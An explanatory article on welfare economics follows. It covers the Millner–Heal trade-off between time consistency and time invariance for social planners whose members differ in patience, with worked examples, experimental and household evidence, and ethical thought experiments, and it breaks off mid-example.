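# The Millner–Heal trade-off between time consistency and time invariance in social planning

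## Three properties of preferences over time, and the claim that groups must be inconsistent

Families save for old age, business partners decide how much profit to reinvest, and countries with oil decide how fast to spend the revenue. In each case several people must share one long-term plan, and they rarely agree on how much the later years should count. Welfare economics, which ranks outcomes by how well off people are in them, treats this as a problem of aggregation, in which the rankings of people who differ in patience must be combined into one ranking of possible futures. By 2015 the standard answer included a warning that a group that gives weight to more than one member's preferences will make plans and later want to break them. Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, replied that this warning conflates separate properties,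 and that a group can keep to its plans if it stops judging the future by the same standard at every date.

People differ widely in how patient they are, even within one country. Pakhnin (2021), in *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, reports on a 2012 survey of 80,000 people in 76 countries, in which 86.5 per cent of the variation in patience was within countries and 13.5 per cent was between them. A national oil fund therefore has to deal with most of this variation among its own citizens.

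### Discounting utility

A person's discount factor, written $\beta$, is the number between 0 and 1 by which she multiplies utility (her wellbeing in a period, on a numerical scale) for each period of delay. The discount rate $\delta$ expresses the same thing as a yearly percentage. With yearly periods $\beta = 1/(1+\delta)$, so a factor of 0.98 goes with a rate of about 2 per cent. A discounted utilitarian is someone who ranks futures by the sum

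$$V(c) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \beta^t\, U(c_t),$$

where $c_t$ is consumption $t$ periods from now and $U$ converts consumption into utility. Paul Samuelson proposed the formula in 1937, and Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, call it the most widely used model of choice over time.

These rates apply to utility. A finance ministry assessing a dam applies a rate to costs and benefits measured in money or consumption. That rate can be well above zero even if the ministry gives everyone's utility the same weight whenever they live, because people who will be richer get less utility from an extra unit of income. Choices about money also depend on the credit market. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, point out that someone choosing between a payment now and a larger one later can draw on savings or borrow to change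 when she spends, so her choice may reveal little more than the interest rate she faces.

The social planner is an imagined decision-maker who ranks futures for the whole group. A utilitarian planner multiplies each member's discounted utility by a welfare weight $w_i$ and adds up the results:

$$W(c) = \sum_i w_i \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \beta_i^t\, U_i(c_t), \qquad w_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i w_i = 1.$$

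Here everyone shares the same stream $c$, as villagers share a fishing ground. The planner is non-dictatorial if she gives positive weight to at least two people with different discount factors.

### Consistency, invariance, stationarity

Any preference over time involves an evaluation date, when someone ranks the options, and the dates when the consumption arrives. Much of the trouble in this literature comes from losing track of which of these has changed. Suppose the choice is between 10 units of utility and 15 units a day later. On Monday, someone can rank 10 on Monday against 15 on Tuesday, and also 10 on Tuesday against 15 on Wednesday. On Tuesday, they can rank the Tuesday–Wednesday pair again. Each of the three properties requires two of these three rankings to agree.

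Millner and Heal write $V_h(c)$ for the value of a future stream $c$ to someone with consumption history $h$. The stream $(a,c)$ consists of $a$ now and $c$ from the next period on, and $(h,a)$ is the history once $a$ has been consumed. The definitions hold for every $h$, every $a$ and every pair of streams $c$ and $c'$.

*Time consistency* means that a plan ranked best today is still ranked best when tomorrow comes:

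$$V_h((a,c)) \ge V_h((a,c')) \iff V_{(h,a)}(c) \ge V_{(h,a)}(c').$$

Someone who on Monday prefers 15 on Wednesday to 10 on Tuesday still prefers it when she wakes up on Tuesday.

*Time invariance* means that the ranking of futures, described by delay from the present, is the same at every evaluation date:

$$V_h(c) \ge V_h(c') \iff V_{(h,a)}(c) \ge V_{(h,a)}(c').$$

Someone with time-invariant preferences who chooses 10 now over 15 tomorrow on Monday will make the same choice on Tuesday. Her ranking is also history independent, meaning it does not depend on what she consumed earlier. A history-independent ranking need not be time invariant, because it can still change with the calendar date.

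*Stationarity* concerns a single evaluation date. Pushing two futures back by a common first period does not change their ranking:

$$V_h((a,c)) \ge V_h((a,c')) \iff V_h(c) \ge V_h(c').$$

Someone who on Monday prefers 10 on Monday to 15 on Tuesday also prefers, still on Monday, 10 on Tuesday to 15 on Wednesday.

Stationarity is the oldest of the three as a formal axiom. Koopmans introduced it in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (1960), and it is the main assumption in the standard derivation of the discounted utilitarian formula. Together with continuity and a condition that keeps the periods from interacting, it rules out all rankings except those with one constant discount factor. Koopmans meant it as a condition on preferences at a single time, not as a statement about keeping to plans. In a 1964 passage that Millner and Heal quote, he and two co-authors explained that their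 postulates concern "only one ordering, namely that guiding decisions to be taken in the present."

Halevy (2015) proved in *Time Consistency* that any two of the properties imply the third. His proof deals with single dated payments, but the definitions above show that the result holds for whole streams too. Suppose someone is time consistent and time invariant. Her Monday ranking of the Monday–Tuesday pair matches her Tuesday ranking of the Tuesday–Wednesday pair because she is time invariant. That Tuesday ranking matches her Monday ranking of the same pair because she is time consistent. So on Monday she ranks both pairs alike, which is stationarity. The other two cases can be proved in the same way.

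None of the three properties implies another on its own. Pakhnin shows this with three short sequences of utility functions, each of which has exactly one of the properties. The table gives numerical versions of these sequences. The discount factor is 0.9 per day unless otherwise noted, and the "extra factor" multiplies all future utility.

| Preferences | On Monday: 10 Monday or 15 Tuesday | On Monday: 10 Tuesday or 15 Wednesday | On Tuesday: 10 Tuesday or 15 Wednesday | Holds |
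|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra factor of 0.6, on Monday only | 10 | 15 | 15 | time consistency |
| Extra factor of 0.6, at every date | 10 | 15 | 10 | time invariance |
| Factor 0.9 on Monday, 0.6 on Tuesday | 15 | 15 | 10 | stationarity |
| Factor 0.9 at every date | 15 | 15 | 15 | all three |

Economists call preferences with the extra factor at every date quasi-hyperbolic. Phelps and Pollak introduced them in 1968, and Laibson made them popular in 1997. A quasi-hyperbolic person plans on Monday to wait for the 15 but takes the 10 on Tuesday, even though she judges by the same rule on both days. Time invariance therefore does not guarantee that people keep to their plans.

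A failure of stationarity also need not involve a change of mind. In *Time consistency and stationarity*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz imagines someone who likes an occasional glass of wine, had none yesterday, will have none tomorrow and knows that she will have one in nine days. She wants wine today and no wine in ten days. That violates stationarity, yet when the tenth day comes she will agree with her earlier self. Schwarz therefore objects to Halevy's set-up, which ranks dated rewards one at a time and so assumes that what comes before and after makes no difference. The objection does not affect the result for whole streams, because those definitions include the history. But the example shows how demanding time invariance is. The wine drinker's tastes are constant in any ordinary sense, yet she violates it because on the tenth day, unlike today, she will have had wine the day before.

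A single discounted utilitarian has all three properties, as the last row of the table shows. On Monday she weights Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday by $\beta$, $\beta^2$ and $\beta^3$, and on Tuesday by $1$, $\beta$ and $\beta^2$. Tuesday's weights are Monday's divided by $\beta$, so her rankings don't change and she is consistent. She is invariant because she starts again from a weight of 1 at each evaluation date. She is stationary because delaying two streams by a day multiplies the value of both by $\beta$. Someone who studied only such people would not need to distinguish the three properties. Halevy remarks that most of the literature had assumed time invariance without stating it, and so had looked for the source of inconsistent behaviour in stationarity alone.

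### The impossibility results

The shortcut causes trouble when it is applied to groups. Marglin (1963) and Feldstein (1964) had already noticed how hard it is to find one constant discount rate for a planner whose citizens discount at different rates. Zuber (2011), in *The aggregation of preferences*, proved a theorem about this difficulty. Suppose the planner is Paretian, meaning that she adopts any preference everybody shares, and is also history independent and time consistent. Then each person's utility must be additive, and social welfare must be a linear combination of these utilities. If social preferences are also stationary, everyone must have the same constant discount rate. Zuber's model gives each person a separate consumption stream. In a sentence quoted by Pakhnin, he wrote that unequal patience "would introduce non-stationarity in the planner's objective," not that it would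 make the planner inconsistent.

In *Collective Dynamic Choice: The Necessity of Time Inconsistency* (2015), Jackson and Yariv consider a group with a common consumption stream. They conclude that if the members' time preferences differ at all, every Pareto efficient and non-dictatorial way of aggregating their utility functions "must be time-inconsistent."

Their working paper opens with a couple, Constantine and Patience, who have discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8 but otherwise identical tastes. They choose by adding up their utilities. Offered 10 units each today or 15 each tomorrow, they compare $10 + 10 = 20$ with $15 \times (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5$ and take the 10. If both options are delayed by a day, they compare $10 \times 1.3 = 13$ with $15 \times (0.25 + 0.64) = 13.35$ and prefer to wait for the 15. Jackson and Yariv call the household time inconsistent.

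The general theorem needs more machinery. Jackson and Yariv represent the planner by a collective utility function $V$, which assigns a number to every common stream once the members' preferences are known. They then define $V$ as time consistent if two conditions hold. The important one is that, for any first-period consumption $c_1$,

$$V(C) > V(C') \iff V(c_1, C) > V(c_1, C'),$$

and the other is that periods in which two streams coincide do not affect their ranking. From Koopmans's theorem it follows that a well-behaved $V$ of this kind discounts at one constant factor. What remains is to show that this factor must belong to one of the members, and for that they use unanimity, the requirement that the planner follow any preference that everyone shares.

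In a three-period example, one member cares only about the first period (discount factor $\beta = 0$), another weights all periods equally ($\beta = 1$), and the planner uses the average, $\beta = 0.5$. Consumption starts out equal in every period, and utility equals consumption. A proposed change adds a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the first period, takes away $6\varepsilon$ in the second and adds $6\varepsilon$ in the third. The impatient member gains $\varepsilon$, and so does the patient one, since $1 - 6 + 6 = 1$. The planner's sum changes by $\varepsilon - 3\varepsilon + 1.5\varepsilon = -0.5\varepsilon$, so she rejects a change that both members want. Jackson and Yariv show how to construct such a case whenever the planner's discount factor matches no member's. A similar construction shows that if she adopts one member's discount factor, her utility function must match that member's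 too, so she simply follows that member's preferences.

Pakhnin points out that Jackson and Yariv use "dictatorial" in an unusual sense. In the rest of social choice theory, a dictator is someone whose preferences prevail whatever the others want. For Jackson and Yariv, it is enough that the group's ranking matches one member's, given the preferences people actually have. A rule that always adopted the median member's discount factor would therefore count as dictatorial, even though a different person might be the median in another population.

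The mathematics is sound, but the condition defined as time consistency is the stationarity formula above with the subscript $h$ left out. Both sides use the same function $V$, with no index for the date or the past, so the condition compares two rankings made from one standpoint. It has implications for Tuesday's decision only if the planner will rank futures on Tuesday exactly as she did on Monday, which is time invariance. Jackson and Yariv never list time invariance among their assumptions, because using an undated $V$ already assumes it. The theorem shows that an efficient, non-dictatorial planner cannot have stationary preferences when people's discount factors differ. Since consistency and invariance together imply stationarity, her preferences must lack at least one of them, but the theorem doesn't determine which.

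Jackson and Yariv partly acknowledge the missing assumption, time invariance, in a footnote. They write that many economists call an agent consistent when she does not overturn her plans, and that "the concepts are similar" as long as agents evaluate streams in the same way in each period. Under that condition, Halevy's result makes stationarity and consistency equivalent, not just similar. Millner and Heal object that a reader would not learn from the footnote that the main conclusion depends on the condition and may fail without it. They add that the paper's informal gloss on stationarity, that rankings "do not depend on when they occur," describes time invariance. Laboratory and household studies of group choice later used the same combined definition.

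Time invariance looked like a harmless assumption because Jackson and Yariv's planner is a rule for turning the members' preferences into a group ranking. Discounted utilitarians have the same preferences on Tuesday as on Monday, so the rule gives the same ranking on both days. Dropping time invariance has a real drawback, because the planner must then let something besides her members' current preferences, such as the date or the past, affect how she ranks their futures.

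The planner can choose whether to accept this inconsistency, though. Constantine and Patience made both calculations on Monday. If they give their utilities equal weight again on Tuesday, the comparison is once more 20 against 19.5, and they abandon the plan to wait. If they instead weight Constantine's utility at 0.5 and Patience's at 0.8, as Monday's plan did for everything from Tuesday on, they get 13 against 13.35 and wait for the 15.

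## The result: a planner can have either property but not both

Constantine and Patience keep to Monday's plan if on Tuesday they shift weight towards the more patient of the two. Millner and Heal generalised this in their Proposition 1, which gives the welfare weights that make a planner time consistent and the weights that make her time invariant. No set of weights makes her both unless everyone with a positive weight has the same discount factor.

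### The weights each property requires

Proposition 1 keeps the utilitarian planner, the discounted utilitarian members and their shared consumption stream, but lets the welfare weights depend on the history $h$:

$$W_h(c) = \sum_i w_i(h) \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \beta_i^t\, U_i(c_t).$$

The planner's weights can therefore change with the evaluation date, but not with the future she is judging or how far ahead the consumption is. She is non-dictatorial at every date.

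Suppose that on Monday she compares the streams $(a,c)$ and $(a,c')$. Both start with $a$, so Monday's utility cancels out of the comparison. The rest of the first stream's value is

$$\sum_i \big[w_i(h)\,\beta_i\big] \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \beta_i^t\, U_i(c_t).$$

On Tuesday, once the group has consumed $a$, the value of $c$ is

$$\sum_i w_i(h,a) \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \beta_i^t\, U_i(c_t).$$

These expressions differ only in their weights. Monday's and Tuesday's rankings therefore agree if Tuesday's weight for each person is proportional to Monday's weight times her discount factor. Repeating the step from date 0 to date $\tau$, and rescaling so that the weights sum to one, gives

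$$w_i(\tau) = \frac{w_i(0)\,\beta_i^{\tau}}{\sum_j w_j(0)\,\beta_j^{\tau}}.$$

A planner with these weights is time consistent. The formula no longer includes the group's past consumption, so her ranking is history independent, but it still changes with the date.

A planner whose weights never change is time invariant. The date and the history enter $W_h$ only through the weights, so this planner ranks futures in the same way at every date.

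The consistency rule multiplies the ratio of person $i$'s weight to person $j$'s by $\beta_i/\beta_j$ each period, while the invariance rule keeps that ratio constant. With annual discount factors of 0.99 and 0.95, the consistency rule raises the patient person's weight relative to the impatient person's by about 4.2 per cent a year. Both rules can hold only if everyone with positive weight has the same discount factor. In that case the planner is a discounted utilitarian whose utility in each period is the weighted sum of the members' utilities.

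### An illustration: 100 units at year 50 or 125 at year 60

In an invented example, two people have the same utility function, discount factors of 0.99 and 0.95, and equal weights at year 0. They can have 100 units of utility each at year 50 or 125 each at year 60.

They will never agree about this. Seen from year 50, the 125 units are worth $125 \times 0.99^{10} \approx 113.0$ to the patient person and $125 \times 0.95^{10} \approx 74.8$ to the impatient one. The planner therefore prefers to wait if the impatient person has less than about 34 per cent of the influence.

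At year 0 the impatient person has half the welfare weight but much less influence over this choice, because fifty years of discounting greatly reduces the value she places on both options. The 100 units are worth $100 \times (0.99^{50} + 0.95^{50})/2 \approx 34.1$ to the planner and the 125 are worth $125 \times (0.99^{60} + 0.95^{60})/2 \approx 37.1$. The planner therefore plans to wait for the 125, which are worth about 108.7 units of year-50 utility.

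When year 50 arrives, a planner with constant weights again gives the impatient person half the weight. She values the 125 units at $(113.0 + 74.8)/2 \approx 93.9$, so she takes the 100. A planner who follows the consistency rule has reduced the impatient person's weight to $0.95^{50}/(0.95^{50} + 0.99^{50})$, or about 11 per cent. She still values the 125 units at 108.7, so she waits for them.

The table gives the value of the 125 units, in utility at the date of the 100, for each planner.

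| Decision | Constant weights | Weights that follow the consistency rule |
|---|---|---|
| At year 0: 100 at year 50 or 125 at year 60 | 108.7, waits | 108.7, waits |
| At year 50: 100 at year 50 or 125 at year 60 | 93.9, takes the 100 | 108.7, waits |
| At year 0: 100 at year 0 or 125 at year 10 | 93.9, takes the 100 | 93.9, takes the 100 |

The constant-weight planner breaks her plan. The other planner keeps hers, but at year 50 she accepts a ten-year wait that she would have refused at year 0 on the same terms. Neither planner is stationary, because each gives different answers to the first and third questions.

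The constant-weight planner changes her mind between years 34 and 35, well before the money is due. The impatient person's influence over the choice rises as year 50 approaches, and it passes 34 per cent at that point. The consistent planner's choices change in the other direction. If she can have 100 units now or 125 in ten years, she takes the 100 in every year up to year 15 and waits for the 125 from year 16 on.

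### A correction to the proposition

Millner and Heal presented both weight rules as necessary and sufficient. In a corrigendum to their paper, Ma (2023) used an example to show that the consistency rule is sufficient but not necessary. Ma also showed that the rule is necessary if all the discount rates are different.

The following example, which is not Ma's, shows how the rule can fail to be necessary. Add a third person to the group above, with a discount factor of 0.95 and the same utility function as the others. The planner's ranking now depends only on the combined weight of the two impatient people, so she can shift weight between them every year without affecting any decision. If their combined weight follows the consistency rule, she is time consistent, even though their individual weights do not.

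The faulty step in the proof is the inference from "the two rankings agree" to "the weights are proportional". If consumption can vary continuously, two weighted sums that give the same ranking must be the same up to a scale factor and an added constant, but this alone does not determine the individual weights. Each person contributes to the sum through her own sequence $1, \beta_i, \beta_i^2, \ldots$, and Jackson and Yariv note that these sequences are linearly independent when all the discount factors differ. Changing other people's weights then cannot offset a change in one person's weight, so the rule is necessary. If two people share both a discount factor and a utility function, changing one's weight can offset a change in the other's.

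The proposition's claim about constant weights has the same gap. The planner could swap the weights of the two impatient people every year and still rank all futures as before. Constant weights are sufficient for time invariance, but they are necessary only under an extra condition, such as distinct discount rates.

The trade-off survives because it does not depend on either formula. A planner who was both consistent and invariant would also be stationary, and a stationary planner of this kind discounts at one constant factor. A weighted sum of utilities discounted at 0.95 and 0.99 has no constant factor if both weights are positive, because the patient person's share of the sum grows the further ahead one looks. In the three-person group, consistency requires the impatient pair's combined weight to fall relative to the patient person's, while invariance requires that relative weight to stay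 the same. The argument assumes that the people with a given discount factor have some net influence. If two of them had exactly opposite tastes and equal weights, their utilities would cancel and the planner would in effect follow everyone else. This can't happen if everyone prefers more consumption to less.

### The same rule from efficient saving

Alcalá (2018), in *On the time consistency of collective preferences*, derived the shifting weights from a model in which a group only tries to save and share efficiently, which suggests that they are more than a device Millner and Heal added to make the planner time-consistent. The group's members jointly own a stock of capital. In each period they decide how much output to reinvest and how to divide the rest, so different people can consume different amounts, unlike in Millner and Heal's model. Each member still has her own constant discount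 factor.

For the group to stay on an efficient plan, the weights must change from one period to the next according to

$$w_i(t+1) = \frac{\beta_i}{\mu(t)}\, w_i(t), \qquad \mu(t) = \sum_j w_j(t)\,\beta_j,$$

where $\mu(t)$ is the weighted average of the members' discount factors. This is Millner and Heal's rule taken one period at a time. In the two-person illustration, $\mu(0) = 0.97$, so the impatient person's weight falls from 0.5 to about 0.49 in the first year.

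The resulting group preference is recursive. The value of a plan today equals the utility of today's consumption plus $\mu(t)$ times the value of the plan from tomorrow on, calculated with tomorrow's weights. Only the group's preference takes this more general form, since the members remain discounted utilitarians. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) reaches the same rule for choices under risk, where the planner ranks lotteries over possible futures and each person's weight must again shrink in proportion to her own discount factor.

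### Planners in the laboratory

By 2014, experiments already seemed to show that groups were time inconsistent. In *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, Jackson and Yariv (2014) asked people to choose on behalf of groups whose members had different discount factors. They reported that three quarters of these planners were present-biased and fewer than 2 per cent were time consistent.

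In the experiment, 60 subjects at a UCLA laboratory each made 38 choices for groups of three. Jackson and Yariv assigned the group members' discount factors because the subjects' own patience is hard to measure. Blue, red and grey tokens stood for consumption in the first, second and third periods. A member with a discount factor of 0.9 received 1 cent for a blue token, 0.9 cents for a red one and 0.81 cents for a grey one. Subjects in the main sessions saw only the resulting payoffs. Their choices were statistically indistinguishable from those of subjects in control sessions, who were shown the tokens and discount factors.

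In one pair of decisions, two members had discount factors of 0.2 and 0.9, and the third received 80 cents whichever stream the planner chose. The planner first chose between the streams $(105, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 160, 0)$. The early stream was worth 105 cents to each of the first two members, and the later one was worth 32 cents to the first and 144 to the second. The second decision delayed both streams by a period, to $(0, 105, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 160)$. The early stream was then worth 21 cents to the first member and 95 to the second, and the later one was worth 6 and 130. A planner who adds up payoffs takes the early stream in the first decision, by 210 to 176, and the later stream in the second, by 136 to 116. More than a third of the subjects chose this way. Only one of the 60 subjects made matching choices in every pair of this kind.

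Millner and Heal object that these decisions test stationarity. The subjects made one-off choices between complete streams, and none revisited a choice after the group had received its first-period consumption. Both planners in the 100-or-125 illustration would have counted as present-biased in this experiment, even though one of them never breaks a plan.

Differences in patience may not explain all of the results, either. Jackson and Yariv estimated that just under a third of their subjects behaved like pure utilitarians, while the others also cared about keeping payoffs equal. Delaying a pair of streams changes how unequal the payoffs are, so concern for equality could have produced some of the reversals.

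### What a test of consistency needs

To test consistency, an experimenter has to ask about the same dated options twice, before and after time has passed. A planner choosing for a group would first choose between two streams that start with the same first-period consumption. After the group received that consumption, she would choose again between the rest of each stream. To test invariance as well, the experimenter would have to offer her the original choice again, with all its dates moved later.

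Halevy ran an experiment of this kind with individuals choosing for themselves. The subjects were first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia who attended the same tutorial every week, so collecting a later payment took no extra effort. In week 0 they chose between $100 that day and various amounts, from $99 to $110, a week later. They also chose between $100 in week 4 and the same range of amounts in week 5. In week 4 they repeated the second set of choices without seeing their earlier answers. The amount at which a student switched to the later payment measured her patience. Switching at the same amount in both week-0 lists indicates stationarity, and switching at the same amount in both lists about weeks 4 and 5 indicates consistency. Invariance requires the "today or next week" answers to match in week 0 and week 4.

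Of the 117 students in the main analysis, 41 had all three properties, 24 had none, 25 were stationary only, 15 were time consistent only and 12 were time invariant only. A one-off test like Jackson and Yariv's would have misclassified the consistency of 40 of them, about a third. It would have classified the 15 students who kept to their choices as inconsistent and the 25 who changed their minds as consistent. In a second version of the experiment, in which students did not know they would choose again, the test would have misclassified 15 out of 59.

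These were choices about money, and Halevy suggests that some students' answers changed because they were short of cash. The data fit this explanation. Of the 25 students who always chose the immediate $100 on one of the two occasions, only 4 were time invariant. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how people's underlying time preferences change, and it did not study planners. But it shows that stationarity is a poor proxy for consistency in practice as well as in theory.

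### Spanish couples

In *Consume now or later?*, Adams, Cherchye and colleagues (2014) studied the purchases of 2,083 married couples from a Spanish expenditure survey that ran from 1985 to 1997. They selected couples who had reported their spending for four quarters in a row. The data covered eight categories of goods. They treated six as private, such as clothing, and two as shared by the couple, such as heating.

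Their method doesn't assume a particular shape for anyone's utility function. For each couple, they checked whether any well-behaved utility functions and constant discount factors could make the observed purchases the best affordable plan at the prices of the time. A loose model can fit almost anything, so they also generated random spending patterns and counted how many the model fit. They scored the model by subtracting the share of random patterns it fit from the share of couples it fit, so a model that does no better than chance scores zero.

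| Model of the couple | Couples that fit | Random patterns ruled out | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared discount factor, fixed weights | 14.0% | 84.9% | −0.01 |
| Separate discount factors, fixed weights | 97.2% | 59.4% | 0.57 |

Adams and colleagues call the first model "time consistent", using Jackson and Yariv's definition. It requires the couple to have all three properties, and it fails. Measurement error doesn't seem to be the reason, because the score stayed close to zero after allowing for errors in prices or quantities. The same model did better for 189 people living alone, scoring 0.14, which suggests that part of the problem comes from combining two people.

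The fixed weights in the second model apply to utility discounted back to the first quarter. When the same plan is valued from a later quarter, each spouse's weight has been multiplied by that spouse's own discount factor once for every quarter that has passed, as the consistency rule requires. Adams and colleagues concluded that differences in patience make households time inconsistent, but Millner and Heal interpret the same result as support for a time-consistent household whose weights change over time.

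Their reading fits the model better, because a couple that passes the second test has bought what it would have bought under a single plan made in the first quarter. But the 97.2 per cent figure is weaker evidence of actual consistency than it appears. The survey doesn't record which spouse consumed the private goods, and the model fits more easily because those goods can be divided between the spouses in any way. The survey also covers only a year, and two people's weights would barely drift in that time unless their patience differed a lot.

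The comparison with random spending shows how often the test would reject a couple with no plan, but not how often it would reject one that reset its weights every quarter, as a time-invariant planner does. Adams and colleagues did test a model with renegotiated weights, and it performed much worse than the one with separate discount factors, but that model gave both spouses the same discount factor. A model with both separate discount factors and renegotiation would fit at least as many couples as the fixed-weight model, which is a special case of it. The purchases are therefore strong evidence against couples having both properties, but only weak evidence for consistency over invariance.

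## Which property a planner should have

Better data on households would show how couples behave, but not how a planner ought to rank their futures. Copying the group's members wouldn't tell her which property to choose, because discounted utilitarians are both time consistent and time invariant. Watching their choices more closely wouldn't help either, because two different measures of a person's welfare predict exactly the same choices.

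### Two measures of welfare behind the same choices

A person's welfare at date $\tau$ might be forward-looking, meaning the discounted sum of her utility from $\tau$ on. Or it might be lifetime utility, counted from a fixed starting date and including what she has already enjoyed. If her past consumption was $x_0, \dots, x_{\tau-1}$ and she now faces the stream $c$, her lifetime utility is

$$Q_i(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1} \beta_i^t\, U_i(x_t) \;+\; \beta_i^{\tau} \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \beta_i^t\, U_i(c_t).$$

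She can't change the first sum, and the factor $\beta_i^{\tau}$ scales the value of every possible future equally, so she ranks futures exactly as a forward-looking person would.

In a group, the factor matters because it shrinks faster for impatient people. Suppose a planner gives fixed weights $w_i$ to the members' lifetime utilities. The past cancels out of every comparison, leaving each person's forward-looking welfare multiplied by $w_i\beta_i^{\tau}$. These are the shifting weights of the consistency rule. Millner and Heal state in their Lemma 1 that a time-consistent planner can be described as giving either shifting weights to forward-looking welfare or fixed weights to lifetime utility, and that nothing in people's choices favours one description over the other.

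Conversely, a time-invariant planner gives fixed weights $y_i$ to forward-looking welfare, which amounts to giving lifetime utility weights proportional to $y_i\beta_i^{-\tau}$. These weights shift towards the impatient over time. Neither planner therefore treats people the same at every date on both measures of welfare, and the choice between the two properties is an ethical one. A survey could ask people whether past pleasures still count towards their wellbeing, but the planner would still have to decide how to use the answers.

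### The twins' bequest

The main argument for consistency is a thought experiment about Ada and Bertha, identical twins who are single, childless and equally wealthy. On their 60th birthday they inherit the fortune of a distant cousin who left no will. Ada is impatient and Bertha is patient. In an illustration with invented figures, each receives 100,000 that earns no interest, Ada's discount rate is 5 per cent and Bertha's is 1 per cent, and utility is the logarithm of consumption. If the model ignores death, each sister spends a share of her remaining money each year equal to her discount rate. Ada starts by spending 5,000 a year and Bertha 1,000. After ten years Ada has about 60,700 left and Bertha about 90,500.

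The argument assumes that equal shares were right when the twins were 60. Invariance requires the planner to judge the remaining money at 70 as she would have judged the same sum at 60. Ada has had the more enjoyable decade, but it is over, and neither sister's preferences have changed. Equal shares must therefore be right again, so the planner moves about 14,900 from Bertha to Ada. A consistent planner would instead keep to the original division. Millner and Heal expect most people to reject the transfer, because Ada should take responsibility for her spending and Bertha should not lose money for being careful. Anyone who agrees, and still thinks equal shares were right at the start, has to give up invariance.

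Equal sums of money correspond to unequal welfare weights. Because Ada discounts more heavily, a steady level of consumption gives her a smaller discounted total than it gives Bertha. *Collective intertemporal choice*, an earlier working paper by Millner and Heal (2015), shows that equal shares are best only if the weights are proportional to the discount rates, here five-sixths for Ada and one-sixth for Bertha. By the time the sisters are 70, the consistency rule has reduced Ada's weight to about 77 per cent, and the best division of the remaining money is the one they already have.

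Invariance also leads to a poor outcome by the invariant planner's own standard. The working paper considers a planner who controls all the spending, foresees that she will want to redistribute later, and does the best she can given what she will do in future. In the twins' case she spends 3 per cent of the joint fund each year and always gives Ada five-sixths of that amount, which largely wastes Bertha's patience. By the planner's own ranking on the first day, this is as bad as losing 55 per cent of the bequest and then letting each sister manage half of what is left. She would do better to give the sisters property rights and not intervene. That is a reason for her to commit herself in advance, but not to change her values, since at 70 she would still think the transfer to Ada an improvement.

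### Memory and the starting date

Millner and Heal give two reasons why a planner might count utility from the day of the bequest. First, people may experience "memory utility", continuing to benefit from past consumption even though this can't be inferred from their choices. Second, a starting date may matter morally even if people care only about the future, and the day of the bequest is the obvious candidate.

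The weights shift only because of the factor $\beta_i^{\tau}$ on Ada's future, not because of memory utility. If Ada at 70 enjoys looking back on her sixties, she will enjoy it whatever the planner does next, so it cancels out of the comparison. The factor means that a unit of utility at 70 adds only about 61 per cent as much to her lifetime total as a unit at 60, even when she assesses that total herself at 70. She could have fond memories without accepting this discounting.

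The appeal to a starting date doesn't depend on such a psychological claim, but its result is very sensitive to the date chosen. A person's birth is at least as natural a starting point for "lifetime utility" as the date of a cousin's death. If the planner had applied the same initial weights at the twins' birth, the weights would have shifted for sixty years, leaving Ada with only about 16,600 of the 200,000.

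### Does consistency hold Ada responsible?

The consistent weights depend on Ada's discount factor and the date, not on what she has spent. In the original story this makes no difference, because Ada spends what the model predicts. The table shows what each planner would do at 70 if Ada had departed from her plan. Bertha has 90,500 in every case.

| Ada's money at 70 | Time-invariant planner | Time-consistent planner |
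|---|---|---|
| 60,700, as predicted | moves 14,900 to Ada | moves nothing |
| 30,000, after a spending spree | moves 30,200 to Ada | moves 18,400 to Ada |
| 80,000, after unexpected thrift | moves 5,200 to Ada | moves 11,600 to Bertha |

The consistent planner wants Ada to have about 40 per cent of whatever money is left. If Ada overspends, the planner gives her some of Bertha's savings, just as she would if Ada had been burgled. If Ada saves more than expected, the planner takes some of her savings away. A discounted utilitarian never departs from her own plan, so these cases don't arise within the model. But they show that consistency gives the intuitively right answer about the twins without holding anyone responsible. Someone who thinks Ada should bear the cost of her choices needs a stronger principle, such as a property right that the planner may not revise.

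The problem comes from adding up utilities. In a sum, the value of giving someone another unit doesn't depend on how much she has already had. A planner who wants past consumption to affect what people receive needs a different formula.

### Letting past consumption count

Hayashi (2011), in *Consistent updating of social welfare functions*, argues for such a formula using Aesop's fable of the ant and the grasshopper. Each has two units of food in summer. The ant eats one and stores the other, while the grasshopper eats both, so one unit is left in winter. If the planner splits that unit equally, the ant gets 1 unit in summer and 0.5 in winter, and the grasshopper gets 2 and 0.5. A consistent planner could choose this split only if she had already favoured that unequal plan in summer.

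Letting the ant keep the whole unit avoids the problem, but Hayashi argues that nobody can justify this by looking at winter alone. The ant wants winter food more than the grasshopper does only in the sense that it would give up more summer food to get it, and equality favours the ant only if the meals eaten in summer count.

Hayashi also rejects the easy answer that the planner should follow the summer plan because she once chose it, which would make her a "slave" of the past. She should be able to justify the decision in winter by the same form of reasoning as in summer, with weights that reflect what has happened since. One formula Hayashi considers ranks outcomes by

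$$-\sum_i a_i\, e^{-\lambda U_i},$$

where $U_i$ is a person's total utility, $a_i$ is her weight, and $\lambda > 0$ measures how much the planner dislikes inequality. If $U_i$ is the sum of past utility $P_i$ and future utility $F_i$, each term becomes $a_i e^{-\lambda P_i} \cdot e^{-\lambda F_i}$. The formula keeps its form, but a person's weight is now lower the more she has already enjoyed. If the animals have equal initial weights, don't discount, and get one unit of utility from each unit of food, the ant keeps the whole winter unit and both end up with a total of two.

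A grasshopper that ate everything because it couldn't store food would be treated the same as one that preferred to sing, so this still isn't responsibility in the full sense.

*Time-consistent fair social choice* (Miyagishima 2023) proves that concern for equality creates a problem for a planner who ignores the past, even when everyone is equally patient. Suppose Al was born rich and wasted his money, while Bill was born poor and saved. Both have a discount factor of 0.5 and utility equal to consumption, so consuming a constant amount in every later period is worth the same as consuming that amount today. Al consumes 20 in the first period and nothing afterwards, while Bill consumes nothing in the first period and 10 in every later period.

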